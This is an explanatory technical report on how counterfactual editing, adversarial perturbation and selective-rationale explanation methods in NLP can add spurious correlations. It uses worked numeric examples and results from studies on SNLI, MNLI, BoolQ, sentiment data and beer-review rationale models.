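# Spurious correlations introduced by counterfactual and adversarial explanation methods in NLP

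## What it means for an explanation method to add a spurious correlation

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to text. Given a film review, it might output "positive" or "negative". Given two sentences, it might output whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, a task known in natural language processing (NLP) as natural language inference. Developers build a classifier by collecting labelled texts, called the training data, and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. They do not write its decision rules themselves. They then measure its accuracy on labelled texts they held back, called the test data. Much of the research on explaining such classifiers used BERT (2018) or RoBERTa (2019), language models that had learned general patterns of English from raw text before being trained on a particular task.

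A model like this has millions of internal numbers and no readable explanation of its decisions. Many explanation methods try to produce one by altering the text and observing the output. Some keep a few words and hide the rest to test whether those words are enough for the classification. Others delete words and measure how far the prediction moves, or replace them with antonyms, synonyms or words suggested by a second language model. Others have paid annotators or, more recently, a large language model rewrite the whole passage. These operations are easy to combine. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) collects 66 studies, and a popular method among them scores each word by its importance to the prediction, blanks out the highest-scoring words, and uses a gap-filling model to insert words that suit a different label. In this report, the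 editor is the person or model that writes the altered text.

Editing leaves artefacts, such as an overused word, a clumsy construction or a pattern of gaps. If an artefact appears more often with one label than with another, the explanation method has itself created a feature that predicts the label.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

A counterfactual is a text altered to show what the label or prediction would be if something were different. NLP papers use the word for three different things. Take the positive review "The new Spielberg film is a delight".

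An editor can change the true label, by writing "a chore" for "a delight". Or the editor can change one concept and leave everything else alone, say by swapping Spielberg for another director. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, write these as $X(Y=\tilde{y})$, the text as it would have been under another label, and $X(Z=\tilde{z})$, the text as it would have been with another value of some property $Z$. A good sentiment classifier should change its output for the chore and keep it for the other director. (The concept can also be one that matters, such as the acting, and then the edit shows how strongly the output depends on it.)

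The remaining kind concerns only the model. For a classifier $f$ and a text $x$, Wang and colleagues define a counterfactual as the text $c$ that minimises the distance $dist(x, c)$ subject to $f(c) = y'$, where $y'$ is a label other than the one the model gave to $x$. The formula does not include the true label. Suppose a flawed classifier switches from "positive" to "negative" when "film" becomes "movie". The new sentence satisfies the formula with only one word changed, although every reader would still call it positive.

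An altered text is an adversarial example if it changes the model's prediction although the correct label should stay the same. Wang and colleagues say that a counterfactual, by contrast, should ideally change the human judgement as well, but the formula for a counterfactual does not require this. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, also distinguishes the two by their relation to the true label, and by how far each may be from the original. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derived conditions under which popular methods for producing the two are equivalent. A search that checks only the model's prediction can return either, so someone has to read the result to find out which it is.

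### The word "not" in two thousand reviews

Let $Y$ be the label and $T$ a feature of the text, such as the presence of a certain word. $P(Y)$ is the share of all texts with that label, and $P(Y \mid T)$ is the share among texts that contain the word. If the two are equal, the word on its own gives no information about the label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) counts any difference between the two as a spurious correlation. That test alone would also include the link between "delightful" and positive reviews, so a spurious correlation must also be a link that does not come from what the label means and may fail on other data. Ravuru and Srivastava apply this condition by asking a language model to propose only patterns that the task does not logically require. An added correlation is a spurious correlation that was absent from the original data and that the explanation method created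 by selecting, deleting or rewriting text.

In an invented example, a dataset holds 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and "not" occurs in 50 of each. An editor rewrites every review so that its label flips. The quickest way to make a positive review negative is to negate it, so 400 of the 500 new negative reviews contain "not". To make negative reviews positive, the editor mostly swaps harsh adjectives for kind ones, and only 50 of the 500 new positive reviews contain the word.

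| Reviews | Negative, with "not" | Positive, with "not" | Negative share of texts with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Edited 1,000 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| Combined 2,000 | 450 | 100 | 82% |

In the combined data, $P(\text{negative} \mid \text{"not"})$ is 450/550, or 82%, while $P(\text{negative})$ is still 50%. Every edited review may be fluent and correctly labelled, so checking the reviews one at a time will not reveal the correlation, which is visible only in counts over the whole dataset.

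In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) model a biased data collector who, on meeting a given word with the "wrong" label, discards the text with probability $r$. If the two labels are equally common, the word then appears with the favoured label at a rate of $1/(2-r)$. A rate of 82% gives $r \approx 0.78$, so for this one word the editor's habit produced the same correlation as discarding 78% of the positive reviews containing "not". More data from the same source would not help, because the expected rate depends on $r$ and not on the number of texts.

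Gardner and colleagues also analyze edits in which the words present, the words changed and the flipping of the label are all independent of one another. They prove that the edited data are then free of single-word bias only if the original data were unbiased, the edits flip the label exactly half the time, or every feature changes in every text. The 1,000 original reviews were unbiased for "not", but the bias appears after editing because the independence assumption fails, as the editor inserts "not" mainly when changing a review from positive to negative. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that dependent edits can introduce bias into an unbiased dataset, and that independence is not realistic for human edits. They advise flipping the label about half the time, in a way unrelated to which words change, and continuing to check the word statistics.

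### Which correlations deserve the name

The same paper makes a much stronger claim, that in a language understanding task every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. "Amazing" may be common in positive reviews, but a competent reader would not decide on that word alone, because it can be negated or used sarcastically. So $P(y \mid x_i)$ should be uniform over the labels for every word $x_i$. But in SNLI, a crowdsourced dataset of sentence pairs for inference, Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words with a statistically detectable lean towards one label. They then fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model gave "entailment" a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 words least tied to it. For "contradiction" the gap was 12.5 points. One-word inputs are very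 unnatural, as they concede, so the figures may not carry over to words in context.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this lumps together different kinds of correlation. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" preserves the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, because it predicts the label but changing it doesn't change the label. Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show that a word can affect the label without predicting it. If negated and plain phrasings are equally likely under both labels, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, though changing either one can reverse it. All words are uninformative at once only when the grammar's probabilities balance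 exactly, which will almost never happen in real text. A correlation is therefore necessary but not sufficient for spuriousness in the causal sense, and someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations are spurious.

The causal test can classify a useful correlation as spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and night-time light, which are correlated because the moon affects both. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable and could be useful.

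The every-word standard soon causes problems when used to build datasets. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs of words leaves the same problem with triples, and a dataset balanced for every combination of words contains nothing to learn. This seems a strong argument against trying to remove every correlation, but a weaker one against using the statistics to find suspicious words.

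The word "not" is the hard case for all of these definitions. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) sorts features by two probabilities. Necessity is the probability that the label would change if the word were replaced. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both, and a model should ignore it. "Not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs it to judge the review but can't judge the review from that word alone. In the invented dataset, the editor's 400 negations do make those reviews negative, but the general rule that "not" signals a negative review is spurious because it doesn't hold across English, as "not bad" shows.

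An added correlation is easier to spot than one that was in the data from the start, because the edited texts can be compared with the originals. However, the comparison does not show whether the correlation is spurious. If the editor's negative reviews had been full of "dreadful", the word's correlation with the label would also have grown, but mostly because of what the word means.

### Two routes of harm

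Explanation methods can introduce a spurious correlation through training. Developers may add edited texts to the training data, as they have done with human edits that flip the label. They may also train a classifier on the words that another model picked out, and Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found that this selection alone can create a link with the label. Either way, the model then learns the artefact. In the combined reviews, a classifier that answers "negative" whenever it finds "not", and "positive" otherwise, is right 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% on the original reviews, which is no better than chance. Forbidding the word may not solve the problem, as Feder and colleagues warn that annotators told to rewrite inference examples without negation may find another shortcut.

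A model does not necessarily learn every pattern in its training data. In MNLI, another inference dataset, "never" is associated with the contradiction label at an odds ratio of 2.86, but Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this alone does not show that a BERT model trained on MNLI uses the word. To test whether a classifier relies on a pattern, they have one language model edit the pattern out of a text while keeping the meaning. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is preserved. They then measure whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. Of ten patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. For sentiment classification, the procedure found no patterns that the model exploited.

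The other route involves no learning. The model is fixed, and the altered texts are used to test it. The "not" classifier scores 85% on the 1,000 edited reviews because the editor's habit happens to match its only rule, so a tester would wrongly conclude that it understands sentiment. The artefact can also be that the altered text is unusual. If three words are deleted from a sentence, the model's confidence in its prediction may fall because those words were the evidence, or because the training data contained no sentences broken in this way. The second possibility is the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, where a model can respond erratically to text unlike its training data.

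An experiment by Joshi and colleagues shows how much a test set's construction can affect results. They tested whether models trained on MNLI assume that one sentence implies another whenever the two share most of their words. On high-overlap MNLI pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6%. On such pairs from HANS, a test set other researchers built to detect this assumption, it scored 56.2%. The older BERT-base scored 82.5% and 12.9%, respectively. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives and sentences opening with "probably", so part of the drop may reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap. It is hard to say how much, because the HANS pairs also overlap completely, while the MNLI pairs only had to exceed 80%.

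The same doubt applies to Ravuru and Srivastava's own check. Their two safeguards establish that the edit removed the pattern and preserved the meaning, but neither rules out that the edit also added something else the classifier responds to.

### Faithful to the model or to the data

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what made the model give its output. Suppose a classifier trained on the combined reviews relies heavily on "not", and an explanation highlights that word. The explanation is faithful, so a developer looking for faults in the model learns something true from it. But it would mislead someone who wants to know what marks a negative film review, because "not" didn't predict whether a review was negative in the original data.

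*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction for Shapley values, an attribution method from game theory that scores each input feature for its importance to a prediction. Calculating these scores requires estimating what the model would output if only some subset $S$ of the features were known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest. The interventional way samples the missing features without regard to the known ones. The observational way samples them from cases that share the known ones, which amounts to computing $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. If "Oscar" and "brilliant" tend to appear together and a classifier uses only "brilliant", interventional values give "Oscar" no credit, but observational values give it some because a review that mentions an Oscar probably also contains "brilliant".

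The interventional answer is true to the model, but, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes, it routinely queries the model on combinations of features that never arise in practice. This is the evaluation route of harm again, since isolating a word's effect on the model can mean feeding it text that nobody would write. Keeping to plausible text avoids this, but then words get credit for the effects of other words they tend to appear with. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and a different option did better in each of their two worked cases, credit risk and biological discovery. Methods that edit text face much the same choice. Simply deleting a word leans towards the interventional side, and filling the gap with likely words from a language model leans towards the observational one.

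## Human edits that flip the label in inference and question-answering data

A person can rewrite a sentence to change its meaning while keeping the English natural. Deleting a word or replacing it with a likely one does not guarantee both. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to make such edits to film reviews and natural language inference examples. Each worker received a text and a new target label, and had to edit the text to fit the label, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Comparing the two versions helps explain the label by showing which words it depended on. Researchers call the combined set of originals and edits counterfactually augmented data, and use it mainly for training.

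The first sentence of an inference pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The labels are entailment, contradiction and, where the premise leaves the hypothesis open, neutral. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use the premise "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza". The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is an entailment. An editor can turn it into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", or by changing "two" to "three". (SNLI's premises are photo captions, and its labels mostly treat whatever a caption leaves out as absent.)

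Kaushik and his co-authors started from 1,750 SNLI training pairs. Workers rewrote each hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with each premise, producing four edited versions of every pair. Three other workers checked each new label. The team discarded about 9% of the data, leaving 6,664 edited training pairs.

The edits should remove spurious correlations because they leave words unrelated to the label in place. "Horror" leaned negative in the original film reviews, but someone turning a negative horror review into a positive one has no reason to change the word, so it appears once with each label. Similarly, when workers edit only the premise in the inference data, the same hypothesis appears with all three labels, so its wording alone can't give the answer. Kaushik and colleagues checked this with a classifier given only the hypotheses. It scored 60.2% on SNLI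 when trained on 8,300 original pairs, and 44.0% when trained on a mix of original and edited pairs of the same total size. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

The mixed training set also changed the accuracy of a BERT model given both the premise and the hypothesis. When trained on 8,300 original pairs, the model scored 77.8% on ordinary SNLI pairs and 44.6% on pairs with edited premises. When trained on the mixed set, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%, a drop of about four points on ordinary pairs and a gain of 20 on edited ones. However, the training and test edits came from the same editing exercise, so a model could also score higher on the edited pairs by learning the editors' habits.

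However, Huang, Liu and Bowman found in 2020 that models trained on the edited SNLI data generalised no better to other datasets than models trained on ordinary SNLI data. Joshi and He tried to explain why.

### Why an unedited clue comes to look spurious

Their explanation starts with a linear model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has robust features $x_r$, whose relation to the label is the same in training and testing, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation to it may change. Given the label, both follow normal distributions:

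$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, \sigma_s^2 I)$$

The two groups behave identically in the original data, so a least-squares model uses both. A robust model would give zero weight to the second group. Its weights are $w_{inv} = [\Sigma_r^{-1}\mu_r, 0]$, where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance matrix of the robust features.

An edit adds a vector $z$ to the example and flips its label. The ideal edit, $z = [-2y\mu_r, 0]$, moves the robust features from the average of one class to the average of the other and leaves the spurious features unchanged. The spurious features therefore average $y\mu_s$ both in the originals, where the label is $y$, and in their edits, where it is $-y$, so their correlation with the label cancels over the combined data. The robust features change with the label and stay correlated with it, so least squares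 recovers exactly $w_{inv}$ without anyone having to identify the spurious features.

But the cancellation applies to everything the editor leaves alone, including robust features. Suppose the robust features come in two sets, $x_{r1}$ and $x_{r2}$, and the editors only ever change the first. Then $x_{r2}$, like $x_s$, appears equally often with both labels, and the model gives it no weight. If every editor changes the verb in pairs like the one about the pizza, those pairs don't train the model to compare numbers.

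Proposition 1 in the paper gives a condition under which such incomplete edits are worse than no edits. Let $\hat{w}_{inc}$ be the model trained with them and $\hat{w}$ the model trained on originals alone. The error of a model $w$ is its average squared distance from the robust model's output, $\ell(w) = \mathbb{E}[(w_{inv}^T x - w^T x)^2]$, on test data where the spurious features have become pure noise. Assume unlimited training data, unit variances and $\|\mu_r\| = \|\mu_s\| = 1$. According to the proposition, $\ell(\hat{w}_{inc}) > \ell(\hat{w})$ whenever

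$$\|\mu_{r1}\|^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767$$

The edited features carry a share $a = \|\mu_{r1}\|^2$ of the squared norm. The model without edits has an error of 1/6, and the paper derives an error of $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{1+a} - a$ for the model with incomplete edits. If the edits cover half of the real evidence, $a$ is 0.5, well below the threshold, and the formula gives an error of 1/3, twice the error without edits.

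The threshold seems to be wrong, though. Edited and unedited robust features both follow the label, so they correlate with each other in the test data, and the proof omits the term for that correlation. Restoring the term, which the paper does not do, gives an error of $\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$ and lowers the threshold to 1/2. In the half-and-half case, the two models then both have an error of 1/6, and each classifies about 76% of test examples correctly, compared with 84% for the robust model. When $a$ is one quarter, the incomplete edits do clearly worse, with an error of 0.3 and an accuracy of 69%.

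Incomplete edits can therefore still do net harm, but only when they miss more than half of the evidence, whereas the published threshold implies that missing a quarter is enough. The comparison also depends on how the spurious features correlate with the label at test time. If that correlation reversed instead of vanishing, the model trained without edits would do much worse.

### Training on one kind of edit

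To look for the same effect in real text, Joshi and He sorted the human edits into six types:

- negation, which adds or removes a word such as "not"
- quantifier, which changes a number or amount
- lexical, which swaps a few words for others of the same part of speech
- insert, which only adds words
- delete, which only removes them
- resemantic, which replaces a short phrase

They trained RoBERTa on one type of edit at a time, using 700 SNLI pairs and an edited version of each, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. The figures are accuracies averaged over five random seeds. Each column is a test set of pairs with one type of edit, along with their originals.

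| Trained on | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insert edits | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. Training on lexical edits raised accuracy on lexical tests and lowered it on the other five. Training on resemantic edits transferred best, probably because replacing any phrase can produce many of the same changes as the other edit types.

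The pattern fits the linear model, but the drop on negation is only limited evidence for it. That test set has only 80 examples, so 14 points is about eleven of them. When Joshi and He drew different subsets of the data, the gap shrank to nine points. Some of the loss could also come from less varied training material, since the edited training sets contain 700 independently written pairs and the baseline contains 1,400. The gap disappeared in a larger experiment with 7,000 training examples, 10% of them edits, where the baseline and the model trained with insertions both scored 77.25% on negation. This effect probably matters little for a developer who adds a modest number of edits to a large dataset.

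The question-answering results are more favourable to editing. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer, and Khashabi and colleagues had already collected human edits for it. RoBERTa did no better than guessing when trained on edits alone, so Joshi and He kept the training set at 9,427 examples and replaced 683 of them with edits of one type. Training on negation edits lowered accuracy on lexical edits from 65.8% to 63.2% and on resemantic edits from 69.0% to 66.7%. But lexical edits helped everywhere, including on quantifiers, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. On BoolQ, learning from one type of edit usually carried over to others, and only negation edits helped most on their own type.

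Real collections mix all the edit types, so in practice it matters whether the mixture is varied enough. With the SNLI training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI, which neither model had trained on, rose as more edit types were included. Edited data gave better results than unedited data below about 2,000 examples, but unedited data did better above that size. This suggests that editors soon start to repeat themselves.

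The edited data also helped less when the starting model was stronger. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on the edited SNLI data, negligibly better than the 59.7% it scored after training on the same amount of unedited data. RoBERTa, the stronger model, scored 70.0% with the edited data and 73.8% with the unedited data. These results do not directly show how current models would behave, but RoBERTa's lower score with edited data is some evidence against human editing as a general remedy.

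### Stronger negation and word-overlap bias

The editors' habits also strengthened a spurious correlation that was already in SNLI, where a hypothesis containing "no", "not" or "n't" was most likely to be a contradiction. Joshi and He found that contradictions made up an even larger share of such hypotheses in the edited data. In the invented example of the 2,000 reviews, by contrast, the edits created the correlation.

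Models trained on the edited data did worse when negation was a misleading cue. One test appends the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to MNLI hypotheses. Accuracy on this test was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on the same amount of unedited SNLI. On MNLI pairs that have a negated hypothesis but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively. Standard deviations across runs were as high as 4.6 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but accuracy was lower with edited data on both tests.

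Negation is rare in the same collection, which helps explain why the hypothesis-only classifier had so little to exploit there. Only 200 of the roughly 6,900 examples that Joshi and He sorted were negation edits, so even a strong label skew among them barely changes an average over the whole dataset.

The other bias is a stronger link between word overlap and entailment. Among pairs where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, entailment was more common in the edited data than in the original SNLI pairs. One likely cause is that the quickest way to make a hypothesis true is to reuse the premise's words. This bias has not been shown to harm models trained on the edited data. On the HANS pairs where high overlap wrongly suggests entailment, models trained on either the edited or the original data scored below 10%, so a stronger bias would hardly show in their scores.

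### The case that edited data helps

Most of the evidence that training on edited data helps comes from sentiment classification. In the original 2019 experiments, BERT trained on 3,400 original and edited film reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, against 80.0% when trained on the same number of unedited film reviews. It also scored higher on tweets (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%). These test sets are better evidence than the edited SNLI pairs because none of them came from the people who edited the training data.

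*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) explains these gains causally. In one of its toy models, a feature $x_1$ determines the label and $x_2$ does not, but the two are correlated because they share a cause. If $x_1$ is measured exactly, least squares gives $x_2$ no weight. If the measurement is noisy, $x_2$ gets some weight because it carries information about the true value of $x_1$. With every coefficient and every noise variance set to 1, the noise changes the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 1 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.2. Similarly, a network that has learned an imperfect representation of sentiment also uses genre to predict the label. Editing sets $x_1$ directly, which breaks its link with $x_2$, so $x_2$ no longer helps predict the label.

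This account predicts that replacing the words that carry the label with random ones before training should hurt a model badly on new kinds of text, while replacing the other words should do much less harm there or even help. The researchers tested both kinds of replacement. For a simple sentiment classifier, replacing the words that people had marked as evidence lowered its score by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp.

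The result was weaker for inference. Scrambling the marked evidence lowered BERT's score by about 20 points on the original dataset and by 21.3 to 31.5 points on others. Scrambling everything else lowered it by 6.2 points on the original dataset and by 2.3 to 5.5 points on others, so the unmarked words still helped somewhat outside the original dataset. This is compatible with Joshi and He, who agree that the edited words matter but dispute that they are the only words that do.

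The difference between the tasks may come from how much of the relevant vocabulary the edits cover. Reviewers express opinions with a fairly limited set of evaluative words, and an editor flipping a long review has to change many of them. In inference, almost any word can decide the label, depending on the other sentence, and one small edit tests only one of those words.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, found the same trade-off for sentiment, sexism and hate speech. Replacing part of the training data with human edits lowered BERT's scores on the familiar dataset and raised them on a different one. For sexism, the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on familiar data and rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on the other dataset. For hate speech, it fell further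 on familiar data, from 0.98 to 0.93, and rose less on the other dataset, from 0.63 to 0.66.

They also compared kinds of edit and found that a mixture was not always best. For hate speech, the best training set combined edits to identity terms with general-purpose edits such as negation. For sexism, direct edits to gender words worked better than the mixture. Variety seems to help only when it covers more of what determines the label.

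### More varied edits

If editors repeat themselves, one remedy is to give them material they wouldn't have thought of. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) does this for GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. A search model, trained on examples of texts with opposite labels, searches millions of passages for ones that could supply a label-flipping phrase. The system then gives GPT-3 the main words from those passages, along with the instructions Kaushik's workers received and four worked examples.

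For the hypothesis "My taxes are $135", GPT-3 wrote "My taxes are not $135" without the retrieved words and "My taxes are probably over $135" with them. A program that classifies edits counted 1,400 negations in the MNLI edits from GPT-3 alone and 691 in those from the full system.

Dixit and colleagues then added about 9,500 edited pairs to MNLI's training data and trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Accuracy on HANS was 68.2% without any edits, 64.4% with GPT-3's unaided edits and 72.6% with CORE's. As Joshi and He's analysis would predict, the repetitive edits worsened the overlap problem and the varied ones reduced it. But with CORE's edits, accuracy rose by only half a point on SNLI and fell by about one point on one of three adversarially collected test sets. In an experiment with 200 MNLI examples, seeing retrieved passages also led crowdworkers to write edits that differed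 more from the originals.

CORE's main weakness is that about 40% of its MNLI edits have the wrong label, judging by a manual check of a sample. The CORE paper checks for new artefacts with Gardner and colleagues' test for words associated with one label, and finds fewer such words than in the human edits. But it reports this test only for film reviews, where 41% of the labels were wrong. Wrong labels weaken the association between words and labels, so the lower count may partly reflect noise as well as variety. The inference edits were not tested, and they included only entailments and contradictions. Any recognisable trace of GPT-3's style in the added pairs would therefore be evidence against the "neutral" label.

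Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, go further and drop minimal editing, though only for sentiment. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on positive sentences and another on negative ones. The copy with the opposite sentiment to the original sentence generates a new one, which must include the original's main concepts, such as "movie" or "plot devices", but can change everything else. With training sets of equal size, a RoBERTa classifier reached 91.9% on Amazon reviews with either these rewrites or human edits, 91.0% with the better of two automatic minimal-edit methods, and 90.4% without any edits. On tweets, human edits still did better, at 80.3% against at most 78.9%.

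A looser rewrite can change more of the robust features, but it also changes words that have nothing to do with the label. In the linear model, the spurious part of the edit vector is then no longer zero, so the cancellation that made editing attractive is no longer exact. The experiments show some sign of this drawback, since rewrites closer to the original gave better results on most of the test sets from other domains. In a sample of rewrites from one version, only about half changed the sentiment. Howard and colleagues warn that automatically written and labelled text may contain artefacts of its own, but they did not measure any.

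### Inference edits written by newer language models

Newer models make the labels more reliable and the edits much cheaper. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) first finds the two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses that are most closely tied to a label. "Nobody is", for example, occurs 1,784 times in contradictions and never with another label. For pairs containing these phrases, gpt-5-mini makes a small change to the premise to flip the label, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. gpt-5-mini and gemini-2.5-flash then check each edit, and the pipeline keeps only those that both accept.

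Keeping the hypothesis fixed directly addresses negation bias, because each suspicious phrase then appears with two different labels. In the resulting test set, hypotheses containing "nobody is" are labeled contradiction exactly half the time. Keeping the hypothesis fixed also prevents human editors from negating it, as they tend to do.

Román Jaimes took ELECTRA-Small, a 2020 classifier already trained on SNLI, and trained it further on 14,631 original pairs, their edited versions and, in each pass, a fresh random sample of SNLI. The main measure was consistency, the share of original pairs for which the model labels both the original and its edited version correctly. Consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. Without the random samples, consistency was the same but ordinary accuracy fell to 84.1%.

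The paper checks that the old cues in the hypotheses are gone, but it does not report testing for new ones in the premises, where gpt-5-mini did its writing. The same pipeline also produced the test set, so a classifier that learned patterns in gpt-5-mini's writing would also become more consistent. There are no results on HANS, MNLI or any other outside data that could show whether this explains the gain in consistency.

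As with CORE, none of the edited pairs is neutral, because the pipeline turns entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other. A model that detected signs of machine editing could therefore rule out the neutral label. Particular words could also become cues. One published example turns a neutral pair into a contradiction by adding "alone" to the premise. In Kaushik and colleagues' data, "alone" was among the ten words that human editors most often inserted into premises to make the same change. One example can't show that gpt-5-mini overuses the word. Training a classifier on only the edited premises would show whether they give away their labels, just as classifiers trained on only the hypotheses did for SNLI.

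## How punctuation can come to predict sentiment when a model selects its own evidence

In a rationale model, a selector picks a few words from the input, and a predictor classifies the input from those words alone. The selected words, called the rationale, serve as the explanation. The model writes no new text, but the selector can still create a correlation because its choice of words can depend on the label.

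*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design and tested it on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For a high appearance rating, a good rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training data contained only reviews and ratings, so the selector (usually called the generator in this line of papers) had to learn to find such phrases without any examples of rationales.

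The selector marks each word with $m_t = 1$ to show it or $m_t = 0$ to hide it. If $z$ is the set of shown words, $p(z)$ the predictor's output and $y$ the true rating, the cost of a review is

$$\|p(z) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|$$

The squared error falls as predictions become more accurate. The length penalty, weighted by $\lambda_1$, grows with each word shown. The coherence penalty, weighted by $\lambda_2$, grows with each switch between hidden and shown words, which favours whole phrases. Training adjusts both parts to lower the combined loss. Later versions for classification replace the squared error with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label. They also set a target for the share of words shown, often 10%, and penalise departures from it.

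The original model worked well. It selected 14% of the words when predicting appearance, and 96.3% of those words came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that selected words by their attention weights.

Part of the appeal is that the predictor never receives the hidden words, so they can't directly affect its calculation. But the selector reads the whole review, so a hidden word can still change the prediction by changing which other words the selector passes on.

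### Words used as a code

Suppose the selector shows only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then get every label right from the word's position. The length and coherence penalties are close to their minimum, yet the rationale explains nothing. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this degeneration. Selecting a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones would work equally well. The selector only needs to work out the label from the full text, so a more capable selector makes the problem more likely. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, also note that the joint objective doesn't prevent the selector and predictor from developing a common encoding if both are powerful enough.

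Yu and colleagues made such a code easy to learn by giving the selector a label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. When the predictor saw 10% of the words, this change raised its accuracy on appearance from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% of a classifier that read the full text. But the share of selected words that matched the human annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%.

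A second experiment used shorter reviews that discussed only appearance, and showed about eight words of each. Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the hidden words to see how much evidence the selector had left out.

| Words shown | Accuracy from shown words | Accuracy from hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Chosen by the original selector | 81.4% | 74.6% |
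| Chosen by the selector given a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |

The last selector's words gave almost the same accuracy as the full text (87.1%), yet hiding them removed no more information than hiding random words. The predictor was most likely responding to a code in the selected words. In a review that compared the beer to swamp water, this selector chose ". looks", "no" and "no".

The evidence against the original selector is less clear. In one set-up it tended to select colour words, and the predictor reached 76.4%, compared with 82.3% from the full text. Most appearance reviews begin with the colour, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector used some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. But colour can also be real evidence about a beer's appearance. Yu and colleagues also expect such codes to be less common when the model predicts a continuous rating,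 as Lei and colleagues' did, because ratings give the selector more detailed feedback than a binary label.

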